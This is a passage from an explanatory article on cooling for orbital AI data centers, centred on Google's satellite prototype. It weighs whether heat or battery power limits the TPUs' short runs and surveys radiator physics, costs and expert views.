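They mention neural cellular automata as a possible basis for the computing. These are networks of many small, identical cells, each of which exchanges information only with its neighbors. Such a network could presumably cover the back of a panel, so each cell's heat would travel only a short distance before leaving the satellite. This would eliminate long heat pipes and much of the temperature drop shown in the table, but it would require an entirely different kind of chip from a TPU, which packs as much computing as possible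 into a small area.

### The numbers that are missing

Neither the 2025 paper nor NPR's and Stanciuc's reports on the flight give the radiator area, chip temperature or power per chip. The reports also omit the number of heat pipes and the fluid in them. The most useful published figure is the 1 kilowatt that the solar panels can generate, which limits how much heat the electronics can give off on average.

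The radiator's area and temperature would be enough to estimate how much heat it sheds. With the power per chip as well, one could calculate whether the radiator can cool a TPU that runs continuously.

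## Whether heat or power ends each run

Press reports agree that the prototype's TPUs run in short bursts, but they disagree about whether heat or low battery power ends each one. If the chips get too hot after 15 minutes, Google needs a larger radiator or a better way to move heat to it. If the battery runs low after 20 minutes, Google needs more solar panels or a bigger battery, and engineers can learn very little about cooling in orbit from the length of a run.

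### Where the 15 minutes comes from

The 15-minute figure predates the flight. On 25 September 2026, six days before the launch, Haslam (2026) wrote in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, on the hardware news site Tom's Hardware, that overheating "limits runs to just 15 minutes". NPR gave the same figure and reason on launch day.

The best clue to the number's origin is in a local news report, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*. Maxwell (2026) wrote there on 5 October that the cooling system "reportedly" lets the chips run for about 15 minutes before they need to cool down. "Reportedly" suggests that the number came from another publication, most likely the New York Times, because Maxwell took the details on either side of that sentence from a Times article of 24 September. However, Maxwell does not credit the Times with this number.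 Google's own post about the satellite's cooling, by Beals, came out the same day.

NPR's reporter interviewed Beals and may well have gotten the number from him, but the sentence containing it cites no source. Rojas repeated that sentence word for word on 29 October, which adds no independent support.

The 15-minute figure was a plan, since nobody could have measured it in orbit yet. Haslam's article appeared more than a month before Beals announced the first response from a TPU on 30 October. On launch day, NPR also wrote that the chips "will run" for 15 minutes at a time.

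The quarter-hour figure may still have come from timing a working TPU in the thermal vacuum chamber, or from a computer model. Engineers could also have rounded either result down to leave a margin. Some rounding seems likely, because a quarter of an hour is a round number.

On 5 November 2026, after the chips had started work, Information Age's *Pings in space* still said the satellite pauses every 15 minutes while its radiators shed the built-up heat. It links to a newsletter about data centers for this claim, not to Google. Its explanation is that a TPU can give off more than 100,000 watts per square metre, while a radiator sheds only around 300.

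Those two numbers determine how large the radiator has to be, but they don't by themselves mean the chip has to pause. A chip with a surface of 8 square centimetres would give off 80 watts at that rate, and a radiator of about 0.27 square metres could shed that heat indefinitely. The chip has to pause only if the radiator is smaller than that, and the length of the run then depends on how much heat the hardware can absorb before it overheats.

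### Where the 20 minutes comes from

The 20-minute figure comes from Tim Fernholz's TechCrunch article of 30 October, the day Google announced the haiku. Stanciuc summarized the article two days later. The satellite generates up to 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes.

TechCrunch's twenty-minute figure is newer, and TechCrunch was in touch with Google, so it deserves somewhat more weight as a description of how Google now operates the satellite. But it may not be a measurement from orbit either. By then the satellite had done only a few short tasks and Google had not yet begun its heat tests, so the figure could be a revised plan.

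Stanciuc's wording also leaves the cause unclear. It could mean that the power supply limits both the number of chips and the length of the run, or that the power supply limits the satellite to one chip, which runs for 20 minutes for a reason the sentence doesn't give.

Neither NPR nor Stanciuc quotes anyone at Google on how long a run lasts or why. Both explanations are secondhand, so it helps to use the physics to check how plausible each one is.

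### How heat would end a run

When a TPU starts work, the radiator is still cool and sheds less heat than the chip produces. The rest of the heat warms the metal of the chip's mounting, the heat pipes and the radiator panel. The run can continue until something reaches its highest safe temperature:

run time = heat capacity × allowed temperature rise ÷ (heat produced − heat radiated)

Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm an object by one degree. For aluminum it is about 900 joules per kilogram, so warming 10 kilograms by one degree takes about 9,000 joules. Copper conducts heat better but stores less than half as much per kilogram.

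Google has not published the numbers needed to apply this formula to its satellite, so this example is illustrative. Suppose the electronics produce 500 watts, the radiator sheds 200 watts, and the remaining 300 watts warm 10 kilograms of aluminum. If the metal can safely warm by 30 degrees, it can store 270,000 joules. At 300 joules per second, it reaches that limit in 900 seconds, or 15 minutes.

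The satellite then has to shed the 270,000 joules of stored heat, which takes 22.5 minutes with the chips off and the radiator still emitting 200 watts. The chips therefore run for 15 minutes of each 37.5-minute cycle, a duty cycle of 40 percent.

The 22.5-minute wait is a minimum because it assumes nothing else warms the metal. The radio and the onboard computer stay on between runs. If they put 50 watts into the same metal, only 150 watts of the radiator's capacity would be left to remove the stored heat. Cooling would then take 30 minutes, and the duty cycle would fall to 33 percent.

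The example also treats the radiator's output as constant, although a warmer panel radiates more. Half a square metre of white panel on the shaded side of the satellite would shed about 158 watts at 20°C and 248 watts at 50°C. Accounting for this barely changes the totals, which come to 15.2 minutes of running and 22.7 minutes of cooling. But cooling would slow as the panel got colder, taking about six and a half minutes from 50 to 40°C and nearly nine from 30 to 20°C.

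Run time is very sensitive to the chips' workload. The table varies the heat produced and keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Heat produced | Heat left to warm the metal | Run time | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 watts | 300 watts | 15 minutes | 40% |
| 425 watts | 225 watts | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 350 watts | 150 watts | 30 minutes | 57% |
| 300 watts | 100 watts | 45 minutes | 67% |
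| 200 watts | None | No limit | 100% |

Cutting the heat from 500 to 300 watts triples the run time. But in every row the electronics average 200 watts over a full cycle, because the radiator can't shed more than that. Running the chips at lower power for longer therefore leaves just as much energy for computing. It may also get more computing done per day, since processors usually do more work per joule at lower speeds.

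Adding metal doesn't raise the average either. With 20 kilograms of aluminum instead of 10, a run would last 30 minutes, but the metal would take 45 minutes to cool, so the duty cycle would still be 40 percent. To do more computing in a day, the satellite would need a radiator that sheds more heat or a chip that uses less power for the same work.

The chip is always hotter than the metal that cools it, so the metal has to stop warming before it reaches the chip's temperature limit. In the earlier illustrative example, a chip producing 200 watts was 25 degrees hotter than the panel beside the heat pipe. If the chip's limit is 85°C, that part of the panel can warm only to 60°C. With the same parts, a chip producing 400 watts would be about 50 degrees hotter than the panel, which could warm only to 35°C.

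A chip that uses more power therefore has a shorter run, because it heats the metal faster and the metal can warm by fewer degrees before the run must end. If the panel started at 20°C, it could warm by 40 degrees with the 200-watt chip but by only 15 with the 400-watt one.

### Storing heat in wax

Engineers can lengthen a run without much extra weight by adding a material that melts. A melting solid absorbs a lot of heat while its temperature barely changes, as ice does in a drink. Paraffin wax is the usual choice for electronics because it is available with melting points from below room temperature to about 60°C.

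A kilogram of paraffin wax absorbs roughly 200,000 joules as it melts. A kilogram of aluminum absorbs only 27,000 joules as it warms by 30 degrees, so matching the wax would take more than 7 kilograms of aluminum. In the example, one kilogram of wax would absorb the surplus 300 watts for another 11 minutes and extend the run from 15 minutes to about 26.

The wax then has to freeze again before the next run, releasing all the heat it absorbed. At 200 watts, this lengthens the wait by almost 17 minutes, from 22.5 to about 39, and the duty cycle is again 40 percent. A wax that melts near the top of the temperature range does slightly better because it keeps the radiator hot for longer, and a hotter radiator sheds heat faster.

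NASA used melting wax to cool the electronics on the Apollo lunar rover. The wax absorbed heat while the astronauts drove, and after the drive they opened covers so that radiators could cool it. This method suits equipment that must run continuously for a set time and can then sit idle.

Wax conducts heat about a thousand times worse than aluminum. The layer next to the hot metal melts first and insulates the rest, so the chip can overheat while most of the wax is still solid. To avoid this, engineers run metal fins or foam through the wax, which adds back some of the weight saved. The container also needs room for the wax to expand as it melts.

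The published descriptions of Google's cooling system don't mention wax. Maxwell describes only layers of conductive material that carry heat from the chips to a radiator panel. If metal alone stores the heat, its mass would be important for checking the 15-minute figure.

### How an empty battery would end a run

A satellite's battery can run down in much the same way as its metal heats up. If the electronics use more power than the solar panels supply, the battery makes up the difference until it reaches the lowest charge the operators allow:

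run time = usable battery energy ÷ (power used − solar power)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the satellite uses 300 watts more than its panels supply and that the battery can spare 100 watt-hours, enough to provide 100 watts for an hour. At 300 watts, the battery lasts a third as long, or 20 minutes.

The wait between runs depends on how much solar power is left over while the chip is off. With 150 watts to spare, recharging would take 40 minutes, plus a few more because a battery returns slightly less energy than it takes in. The duty cycle would be about a third. As with heat, more storage lengthens both the run and the wait, so a battery twice the size would run the chip for 40 minutes and then need about 80 to recharge.

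The formula counts only the usable energy because lithium-ion batteries wear out faster when they discharge deeply. A satellite that made ten runs a day would go through 3,650 cycles in its planned year. Operators might therefore use only a third of the capacity, in which case 100 usable watt-hours would require a 300-watt-hour battery weighing about 2 kilograms.

A battery that small would suit the prototype's almost constantly sunlit orbit, but it could provide little extra energy when the computer needs more power than the panels supply.

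The choice of spacecraft also suggests that power, rather than heat, ends each run. According to Maxwell, Google put its chips inside a ready-made Planet satellite, which reportedly brought its timeline forward. Planet designs its satellites mainly to photograph the Earth, so the solar panels and battery probably suit a camera better than a data center chip.

Sanseviero's remark about stored solar energy, which Stanciuc took from a post on X, is the most direct hint that the battery matters. In an orbit with almost constant sunlight, a chip would not need stored energy if it drew less power than the panels supply.

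This is suggestive but weak evidence. Satellites commonly connect the battery and the solar panels to the same supply line, and the battery provides extra power when demand suddenly jumps, even if the panels produce enough on average. The satellite may also have turned its panels partly away from the Sun to point an antenna at the ground station. Sanseviero's social media post was meant to celebrate a poem, not to describe the power system.

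### Why one chip at a time

A 1-kilowatt satellite may not be able to power all four of its TPUs at once. If each chip uses 400 watts and everything else on board, including the computer that feeds the chips data, uses 350, the satellite would need 750 watts to run one chip, 1,150 to run two and 1,950 to run all four. The panels could then support one chip but not two.

With these invented numbers, the 1-kilowatt supply explains why the chips take turns, but not why a single chip has to stop. With one TPU running, the satellite would use 750 watts, less than the 1,000 supplied, so the battery would never run down. Power could end the run after 20 minutes only if the satellite, with one TPU running, used more than its panels deliver.

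That could happen in several ways. "Up to 1 kilowatt" is presumably the output of new panels that directly face the Sun, and panels turned 45 degrees away would produce only about 700 watts. The chip and its supporting computer may also use more power than the example assumes. Or the kilowatt may be the most the satellite's wiring can deliver from the panels and battery together, with the panels producing less.

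A limit on how many chips can run at once is also different from a limit on how long they can run. In the example above, a battery could cover a shortfall of 150 watts for 40 minutes, letting two chips run side by side for a while. If the satellite can never run two chips at once, the obstacle is more likely a maximum in watts, such as the rating of a power converter, which extra stored energy wouldn't raise.

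So power could easily limit the number of chips on a satellite while heat limits the length of each run. This would fit NPR's explanation of the short runs and TechCrunch's explanation of the single chip, and would leave only the difference between 15 and 20 minutes unexplained.

Haslam offers some support for this combination. The headline of 25 September includes both the 1,000 watts of solar power and the 15-minute limit, which is blamed on overheating. So the size of the power supply was public before the launch, when reporters were attributing the short runs to heat.

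### Why the length of a run can't settle it

Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that "using more power to do the computations means dumping more heat" into a confined space. The power used in the battery formula therefore nearly equals the heat produced in the heat formula. A heavier workload shortens a run whether heat or power is the limit.

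Each formula can also produce either of the reported times. A battery with 75 usable watt-hours instead of 100 would run down in 15 minutes instead of 20. In the heat example, a run would last 20 minutes instead of 15 if the electronics produced 425 watts of heat instead of 500. A change that small could come from a lighter workload, a better estimate of the chip's power or a slightly smaller safety margin.

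The two limits can also be close together. In a satellite that combined both examples, the electronics would use 500 watts, the radiator would shed 200, and the solar panels would supply 200. The metal would reach its highest safe temperature after 15 minutes, with 25 of the battery's 100 usable watt-hours left. Heat would end the run five minutes before the battery would have.

If the metal on this satellite started 15 degrees colder, it could warm by 45 degrees instead of 30. It would then reach the heat limit after 22.5 minutes, but the battery would end the run first, after 20 minutes. Power could therefore end the satellite's first run after a long rest, and heat could end later runs that start before the metal has fully cooled.

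Aging could also change which limit comes first between the first month of the mission and the last. A battery loses capacity with every charge and discharge, so runs would reach the power limit sooner. The paste between the chip and its metal plate can also dry out, and the chip would then reach its heat limit sooner.

Improving only the battery or only the metal that absorbs heat would bring little benefit on a satellite like this. If Google doubled the usable battery energy in the combined example, heat would still end runs after 15 minutes. If it doubled the amount of metal instead, the battery would run out after 20 minutes.

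### Readings that would settle it

Satellites routinely record their temperatures and battery charge and send them to the ground, so Google's engineers can almost certainly tell whether heat or power ends each run. The table lists the readings they would expect in each case.

| Reading or test | If heat ends the run | If the battery ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature at shutdown | At its limit | Below its limit |
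| Battery charge at shutdown | Above its minimum | At its minimum |
| Starting with colder metal | Longer run | Almost no change |
| Starting with a fuller battery | No change | Longer run |
| Recovery in the Earth's shadow | As fast as usual, or slightly faster | Stops until the satellite is back in sunlight |

Engineers have to measure the temperature on the chip itself, because a sensor on the radiator could show a safe 50°C while a chip behind a poor thermal joint was already too hot. They also need to know how fast the chip was working, because many processors slow down automatically when they get hot. Such a chip could stay at its temperature limit for an hour, computing more and more slowly, until the battery ended the run.

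Google might also stop each run with a timer, well before anything reaches a limit. The engineers could still work out which limit was closer. For example, the chip might be 10 degrees below its limit and warming by 2 degrees a minute, while the battery is 50 watt-hours above its minimum and losing 5 watt-hours a minute. The chip would reach its limit in about five minutes and the battery in ten, so heat would be the closer limit.

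The wait between runs helps show whether heat or power ended the last one, because cooling and recharging depend on different things. A radiator cools more slowly if the satellite turns it towards the Sun or the Earth. A battery charges more slowly if the solar panels turn away from the Sun, or if the radio is sending data to the ground.

The Earth's shadow offers the clearest way to tell whether heat or power is the limit. At 800 kilometres, the altitude Information Age gives for the satellite, an orbit takes about 101 minutes, and up to 17 of those would be in shadow around one of the solstices. In shadow, the battery can't charge and also has to power the radio and onboard computer, while the radiator sheds heat as usual. Longer waits between runs during this season would therefore suggest that the battery is the limit.

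Google could get an answer sooner by running one TPU at several power levels and timing each run. In the heat example, a run lasts 15 minutes at 500 watts and 30 minutes at 350 watts, so an hour would fit four back-to-back runs at 500 watts and two at 350. If the number of runs per hour is plotted against power, the points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 200 watts, where a run could continue indefinitely.

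The line reaches zero at roughly the power the radiator can shed if heat ends the runs, or at the power the solar panels supply if the battery does. A real radiator would bend the line a little, because it sheds more heat as it warms. But Google knows how much power its solar panels produce, so it could rule out the battery if the line reached zero well below that figure.

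## What engineers and companies say heat means for orbital data centers

Some engineers think heat is the main obstacle to computing in orbit. Companies that plan to build orbital data centers call it a solvable design problem, and others expect launch prices or repairs to determine whether these data centers are viable before heat does. Many of these people have a commercial interest in the answer, and most were talking about large satellites in general rather than Google's prototype.

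### Comments on Google's satellite

Beals leads Project Suncatcher and has good reason to want it to succeed, but has claimed little for this satellite. In the remarks to NPR about heavy radiators and a minimal test, Beals was describing the prototype, not making predictions about larger spacecraft.

Lucia spoke to NPR for the same launch-day story, but about satellites in general. Lucia was concerned that heat builds up in a confined space as the computers inside use more power, but did not say this would defeat Google's design. Lucia said the idea sounds "very sci-fi" but that researchers have already proven much of the technology. Lucia co-founded Efficient Computer, a startup that designs low-power processors, and so has a commercial interest in efficient chips.

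Some press coverage went further. The summary of Udinmwen's TechRadar article, *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (2026), warned that "Heat could become Google's biggest obstacle". The article appeared four days before the launch, so the warning was a judgment about the plan rather than the satellite's performance.

### Heat as the main obstacle

Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds space probes and does not sell computing, makes the most detailed version of this argument. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) treats cooling as a constraint on the whole spacecraft and "not a secondary packaging detail". Every extra kilowatt of computing needs more radiator, and each way of reducing the radiator causes a problem elsewhere.

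A hotter radiator can be smaller, but it also leaves the chips hotter. Fast processors lose efficiency and wear out sooner well below the temperature that would destroy them. Pumping coolant faster brings the chips closer to the radiator's temperature, but the pumps use power that also ends up as heat. A larger radiator is hit more often by micrometeoroids and debris, so engineers have to divide it into sections that they can shut off separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight. A wide radiator also makes the satellite harder to turn.

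*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers can manage limits like these through the choice of orbit, workload and design, but can't eliminate them, even with better operations. Repairs might keep a satellite working for longer, but it would still need the same radiator area to shed the same heat.

Sameh Tawfick, a University of Illinois professor who studies structures for space, told IBM's *One giant leap for AI* that many existing materials hold up poorly in long-term tests for use in space. Ultraviolet light and atomic oxygen attack their chemical bonds, and radiators for large data centers would expose a large surface to both. Tawfick's team develops new materials and ways to manufacture structures in orbit, so it would benefit if companies decided they needed them. Tawfick does not oppose orbital computing and urges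 critics to ask who could help solve a problem instead of saying "it won't work".

Tony Pan, the founder of Borrowing Arrows, complained in a World Economic Forum article, *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (2026), that heat was not getting enough attention, and wrote that cooling may be the biggest obstacle the industry has yet to reckon with. *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on the physics blog nanoscale views, went further and rejected orbital data centers at present or near-future levels of technology, partly because a vacuum insulates so well.

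Some of the best evidence that cooling is difficult comes from executives who want orbital data centers to succeed. Philip Johnston, founder and chief executive of Starcloud, the startup that flew an Nvidia H100 in 2025, estimated that heat takes up about 70 percent of the company's engineering time. He gave the estimate on *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Avi Shabtai, who runs the space computer developer Ramon.Space, calls orbital data centers "the opportunity of the century", but he named thermal management among the significant challenges in an interview with Via Satellite (2026).

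None of this shows that heat will decide whether orbital data centers are feasible. In Turyshev's worked example, the radiators cover less than half the area of the solar panels, and few people argue that the panels make orbital data centers impossible. Turyshev considers two kinds of orbital computing credible in the near term: processing data that satellites have collected, and adding computers to communications satellites. General computing for people on the ground would have to meet several conditions at once, including very low launch and satellite construction costs.

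News coverage of Turyshev's paper left some of this out. In *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, Tomaswick (2026) describes the physical constraints as prohibitive, although he also mentions the near-term uses. "Wall" is a poor description of Turyshev's result, which is closer to a burden that grows with every kilowatt than to a fixed limit.

### Heat as a solvable design problem

SpaceX makes the most confident claim for cooling in orbit. Its page *STARMIND* advertises a planned series of computing satellites, the first of which is called AI1. "Heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space", SpaceX says, so the satellites need no chillers, cooling towers or fans. The company says this cuts the power used for cooling by a factor of ten.

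SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Brookings' *orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* points out that the company relied on the idea of orbital data centers in that offering, despite questions about whether large ones can be cooled. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that most of the future value SpaceX claims for itself depends on orbital data centers.

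The claim about power is plausible. Google and Meta, which are among the most efficient operators, use roughly 7 to 10 percent of their data centers' electricity for cooling, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). A tenfold cut would bring that to about 1 percent or less. A radiator needs no electricity to shed heat, although a satellite of this size would probably use some to pump coolant.

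But "freely" describes the running cost. The company still has to build and launch the radiator, and a low electricity bill doesn't mean the radiator is light. SpaceX's page discusses launch mass, solar power and chip supply as the constraints the company has to solve for very large-scale computing, but it does not list heat among them.

Johnston agrees with the critics that the vacuum makes cooling difficult, and wants to run the radiators as hot as possible. Running the chips hotter would allow this but shorten their lives, so Johnston also suggests heat pumps, which work like refrigerators. A pump could take fluid at 60°C from the chips and heat the radiator to 100°C, so that each square metre would radiate about 57 percent more heat. But the pump would also use power, which the radiator would have to shed as additional heat. Forethought briefly considered heat pumps and thought they weren't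 worth the trouble.

Starcloud has hired people with relevant experience, including the engineer who designed the thermal system for NASA's Europa Clipper, a large probe bound for one of Jupiter's moons. Johnston said Starcloud's next satellite would pump fluid past the chips and out to a very large folding radiator, which the company had already tested in thermal vacuum chambers. The satellite would use about 8 kilowatts and a later model about 200, a step Johnston described as "pretty simple".

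Physics supports the companies on the basic question, because a panel large enough to power the chips is also large enough to cool them, as long as the heat spreads evenly. In a flat panel with solar cells on the front, chips in the middle and a radiator on the back, the cells turn some of the sunlight into electricity, and the chips turn that electricity into heat. All the sunlight the panel absorbs therefore ends up as heat, just as it would in a plain black plate. Such a plate settles at about 58°C if it faces the Sun and radiates from both sides, which a chip can tolerate.

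*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite of this kind, much like the integrated design Google has suggested for the distant future. Its radiator would also support the solar cells, which saves the weight of a separate structure. Spreading heat from small, hot chips across the whole panel is difficult, and according to the paper, this limits how large the panels can be. The paper also calls designing a complete satellite "a huge undertaking".

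People who don't sell satellites have reached similar conclusions. Longest Path Search's *Cooling in space* (2026) works through the radiation physics to examine whether heat is a fundamental limit on orbital data centers, and concludes that cooling is "definitely doable". Forethought, a nonprofit research group, expects radiators to account for only 2 to 5 percent of an orbital data center's total cost and concludes that cooling is unlikely to be a major bottleneck.

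Google's position is more cautious than SpaceX's. Google concluded in its 2025 research that the core concepts "are not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot*. It listed thermal management among the remaining engineering challenges. The company would profit from a cheaper way to run AI, but its claim is modest, since many things that physics allows are too heavy or expensive to build.

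Experience in orbit is the weakest part of the optimists' case. Johnston told IBM that Starcloud had proved that heat and radiation were "solvable issues" by running an H100 in space. But in the Sequoia interview, he said that the first satellite could not run continuously. Starcloud had submerged its electronics in a material that absorbs heat as it melts, and the computers presumably had to stop until it froze again. The satellite showed that a powerful chip could work in orbit for a while, but it did not show that one could run all day, as a data center must.

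Forethought's low cost estimate also depends on hardware that nobody has used in orbit at this scale. It assumes light carbon-fibre panels that are thinner than the prototypes engineers have built and tested on the ground. A real radiator also has to unfold after launch, survive small punctures and keep its coating in good condition for years. Meeting any of these requirements could make it heavier than the calculation allows.

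### Repairs, launches and cost

Lucia was also concerned about upkeep. A technician can replace a failed chip on the ground, but Lucia told NPR that the cost and complexity of such work grow "by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100" in orbit, so computing there would need to bring a large benefit to be worthwhile.

Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It estimates that a data center without repairs would lose 9 percent of its remaining chips each year, or 38 percent of the original chips over five years. The solar panels and radiators that served those chips would then be underused, so Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. That may be too much, because on its own assumptions an average of only about 20 percent of the chips would be out of service over the five years.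 But chips could fail more often in orbit than on the ground.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested launching spare chips as the simplest solution. Johnston also plans to do without repairs, at least for the first few generations of satellites, and to include backups for critical systems. The H100 on Starcloud's first satellite had not needed a restart by the time of the Sequoia interview, although Johnston said the power delivery and data storage might need more attention. The chip's record is encouraging, but one chip is too few to estimate a failure rate, especially if it is off much of the time.

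Launching enough satellites is another obstacle. Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* that competing with data centers on Earth would take a very large number of launches, even with cheaper rockets. Turyshev's figures give an idea of the scale. Meeting just the low estimate for growth in American data center demand from 2023 to 2028 would take 170,000 satellites with 100 kilowatts of computing each. At four satellites per Falcon 9, the number Tomaswick uses, that is 42,500 launches. (Tomaswick's article gives almost 9,000 for the whole five years, which appears to be the number needed each year.)

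Johnston expects Starship, the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, to carry 50 of Starcloud's 200-kilowatt satellites at a time. The same amount of computing would then take about 1,700 launches. Starcloud's plans therefore depend heavily on SpaceX, which has yet to finish the rocket and intends to compete with Starcloud.

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, built a public calculator to compare the costs. At launch prices current when IBM's article appeared, it showed an orbital data center costing more than three times as much as an equivalent one on Earth. McCalip concluded that "the physics doesn't immediately kill it, but the economics are savage". Varda makes products in orbit and returns them to Earth, so it would also benefit from cheaper launches, but it does not sell orbital computing.

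Beals is also doubtful about the near future, and told NPR that computing in orbit would probably take more than five years to become cheaper than computing on Earth. Beals said that technical success would not help much if orbit always remained too expensive to be practical. This caution is somewhat more credible because the head of an orbital computing project would usually gain from sounding more hopeful.

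Others give quite different dates. The table includes a prediction by SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk and an estimate by Deutsche Bank, both from *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026).

| Who | When orbit could compete on cost | Interest or role |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Within two to three years of February 2026 | SpaceX builds rockets and plans computing satellites |
| Philip Johnston | Once Starship flies often, probably after mid-2028 | Starcloud plans to sell orbital computing |
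| Forethought | Within three to five years of May 2026, if Starship stays on schedule | Nonprofit research group |
| Travis Beals | More than five years after October 2026 | Leads Google's project |
| Deutsche Bank | Well into the 2030s, and then only close to parity | Investment bank |

The two people who would gain the most from early enthusiasm are also among the most optimistic. Skeptics can also have business interests. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called the idea of orbital data centers "ridiculous" in present conditions, according to IBM. OpenAI competes with the AI business that Musk merged into SpaceX.

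Even if cost is the deciding factor, it depends partly on heat. Rocket companies charge by weight, so a heavy radiator matters more when launch prices are high. A smaller radiator weighs less but runs hotter, which makes the chips hotter and wears them out sooner. A company could save on launch costs with a lighter cooling system, then lose those savings when chips fail and nobody can replace them.

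### From a small prototype to a large satellite

The short runs on Google's prototype don't show that heat will make larger satellites unworkable, even if heat is what ends the runs. Any chip will overheat if its radiator is too small, and Google used a ready-made satellite. In the earlier example of a 15-minute run, the electronics produced 500 watts and the radiator could shed only 200. A radiator two and a half times as large would let those electronics run continuously.

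Radiating area can also grow in proportion to the number of chips. If one chip needs half a square metre of radiator panel, a hundred chips need 50 square metres, and the solar panels have to grow by the same factor. Scaling up depends mainly on whether a company can afford to build and launch that many panels, which can't be determined from how long a run on the prototype lasts.

A satellite can also be useful without running at full power all the time. SpaceX lists AI1's peak computing power as 150 kilowatts and its average as 120. The company doesn't explain the difference, which could come from heat, the power supply or changing demand. A pause every 15 minutes would be a serious drawback for a commercial data center, but an occasional slowdown might not be.

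A successful prototype wouldn't prove that large satellites will work, either. AI1's computers would use up to 150 times as much power as the prototype's solar panels can generate. Moving heat is harder on a larger satellite, even if the radiator grows in proportion to the heat. To shed a hundred times the heat, a square radiator has to be ten times as long and ten times as wide, so heat from a central computer travels about ten times as far. Heat pipe capacity is measured as power multiplied by distance, so this satellite would need about a thousand times the capacity. It would probably have to pump its coolant instead, or spread its chips across the radiator.

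The risk of punctures also grows with a radiator's area. If a small radiator has a 1 percent chance of a puncture during its working life, then by Turyshev's formula, one with a hundred times the area would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one puncture. A satellite with many separate heat pipes might lose only a little of its cooling, but a leak in a single pumped loop could disable the whole system.

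Short runs also don't test the hardest part of cooling a data center, which is shedding heat all day as fast as the chips make it. The prototype could test this by running a chip at a power low enough for its temperatures to settle. Google would learn more about a large satellite from that than from many short runs at full power.

Starcloud's first small satellite used a tank of melting material for cooling, while its planned second one uses pumps and a folding radiator. The first satellite completed short runs successfully but could not run continuously. Because the cooling systems are so different, neither result gives much evidence of how well the second will work.

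### Where the views part

Everyone in this argument uses the same law of radiation, but their assumptions about the radiator's size differ. Forethought assumes a flat panel that radiates from both sides. Turyshev lowers the estimate of how much heat a panel can shed to account for warmth from the Sun and the Earth, and for parts of the spacecraft that block its view of space. A satellite's radiator can avoid most of the sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit, so the heat it can shed depends largely on how well a large panel can stay edge-on to the Sun.

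They disagree more sharply about weight. Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellite would weigh less than half as much per kilowatt as the lightest complete satellite in Turyshev's main estimate. The radiator accounts for only part of that gap, and its share depends on how much structure and puncture protection a thin panel needs.

Launch price determines how much a radiator's weight matters. Johnston expects orbit to become competitive at around $500 per kilogram, while Forethought estimates that a whole data center would need a price of about $100 per kilogram. Even a light radiator adds noticeably to the bill at today's prices, but a company could afford a fairly heavy one at Forethought's price.

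The last disagreement is about operating temperature. Johnston would like radiators to run as hot as 100°C, while Forethought assumes 20 to 40°C in its estimate, which puts less stress on the chips but requires more radiator area. Google also avoided running the chips hotter than usual in its 2025 design.

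## How large, heavy and costly the radiators must be

For each kilowatt of computing, a satellite needs about 2.9 square metres of solar panel and, if it keeps its radiator edge-on to the Sun, a little under 1 square metre of radiator. The radiator's weight is much less certain, with published figures ranging from less than 1 kilogram per square metre to more than 17. At today's launch prices, the lightest radiator would cost about $9,000 per kilowatt to launch and the heaviest about $190,000.

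### Radiator area compared with solar panel area

A solar panel that turns 25 percent of sunlight into electricity produces about 340 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, so generating a kilowatt takes 2.9 square metres. The chips turn that kilowatt into heat. A radiator at 330 K (57°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 605 watts per square metre of surface, or 1,210 watts per square metre of radiator if both faces have a clear view of space. Shedding the kilowatt takes 0.83 square metres of radiator. The solar panel itself radiates away the heat from sunlight that its cells don't convert.

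The table shows how many square metres of two-sided radiator are needed to shed a kilowatt of heat in less ideal conditions. The figures are based on 60 watts per square metre of infrared from the Earth on each face, as before, and white paint that absorbs 20 percent of sunlight when new.

| Conditions | At 27°C | At 57°C | At 77°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs no heat | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Edge-on to the Sun, warmed by the Earth | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
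| Facing the Sun, new white paint | 2.30 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Facing the Sun, paint darkened to absorb 40 percent | 6.16 | 1.83 | 1.15 |

The radiator is smaller than the solar panel in every case except the cool radiator with darkened paint in full sunlight. A radiator at 57°C and edge-on to the Sun has about a third of the solar panel's area. Turning the radiator to face the Sun increases the area needed by 63 percent at 27°C, but by only 24 percent at 77°C.

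Published estimates agree with this when they use the same assumptions. *AsterMind V1* (2026), a paper on computing in space, cites an estimate that 4 square metres of panel at 45°C can shed 4 kilowatts with both faces towards deep space, which matches the result from the radiation law.

Turyshev arrives at much larger areas, 2.5 square metres of radiator and 5.6 of solar panel for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. Both figures are higher because the satellite uses another quarter of a kilowatt for pumps, pointing and other equipment. The radiator runs at 77°C, but the spacecraft blocks 15 percent of the radiator's view of space. The radiator also absorbs 150 watts per square metre from its surroundings, which adds 30 percent to its area. The calculation appears to count only one radiating face, so a panel that radiated equally well from both could be half the size.

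### What radiators weigh

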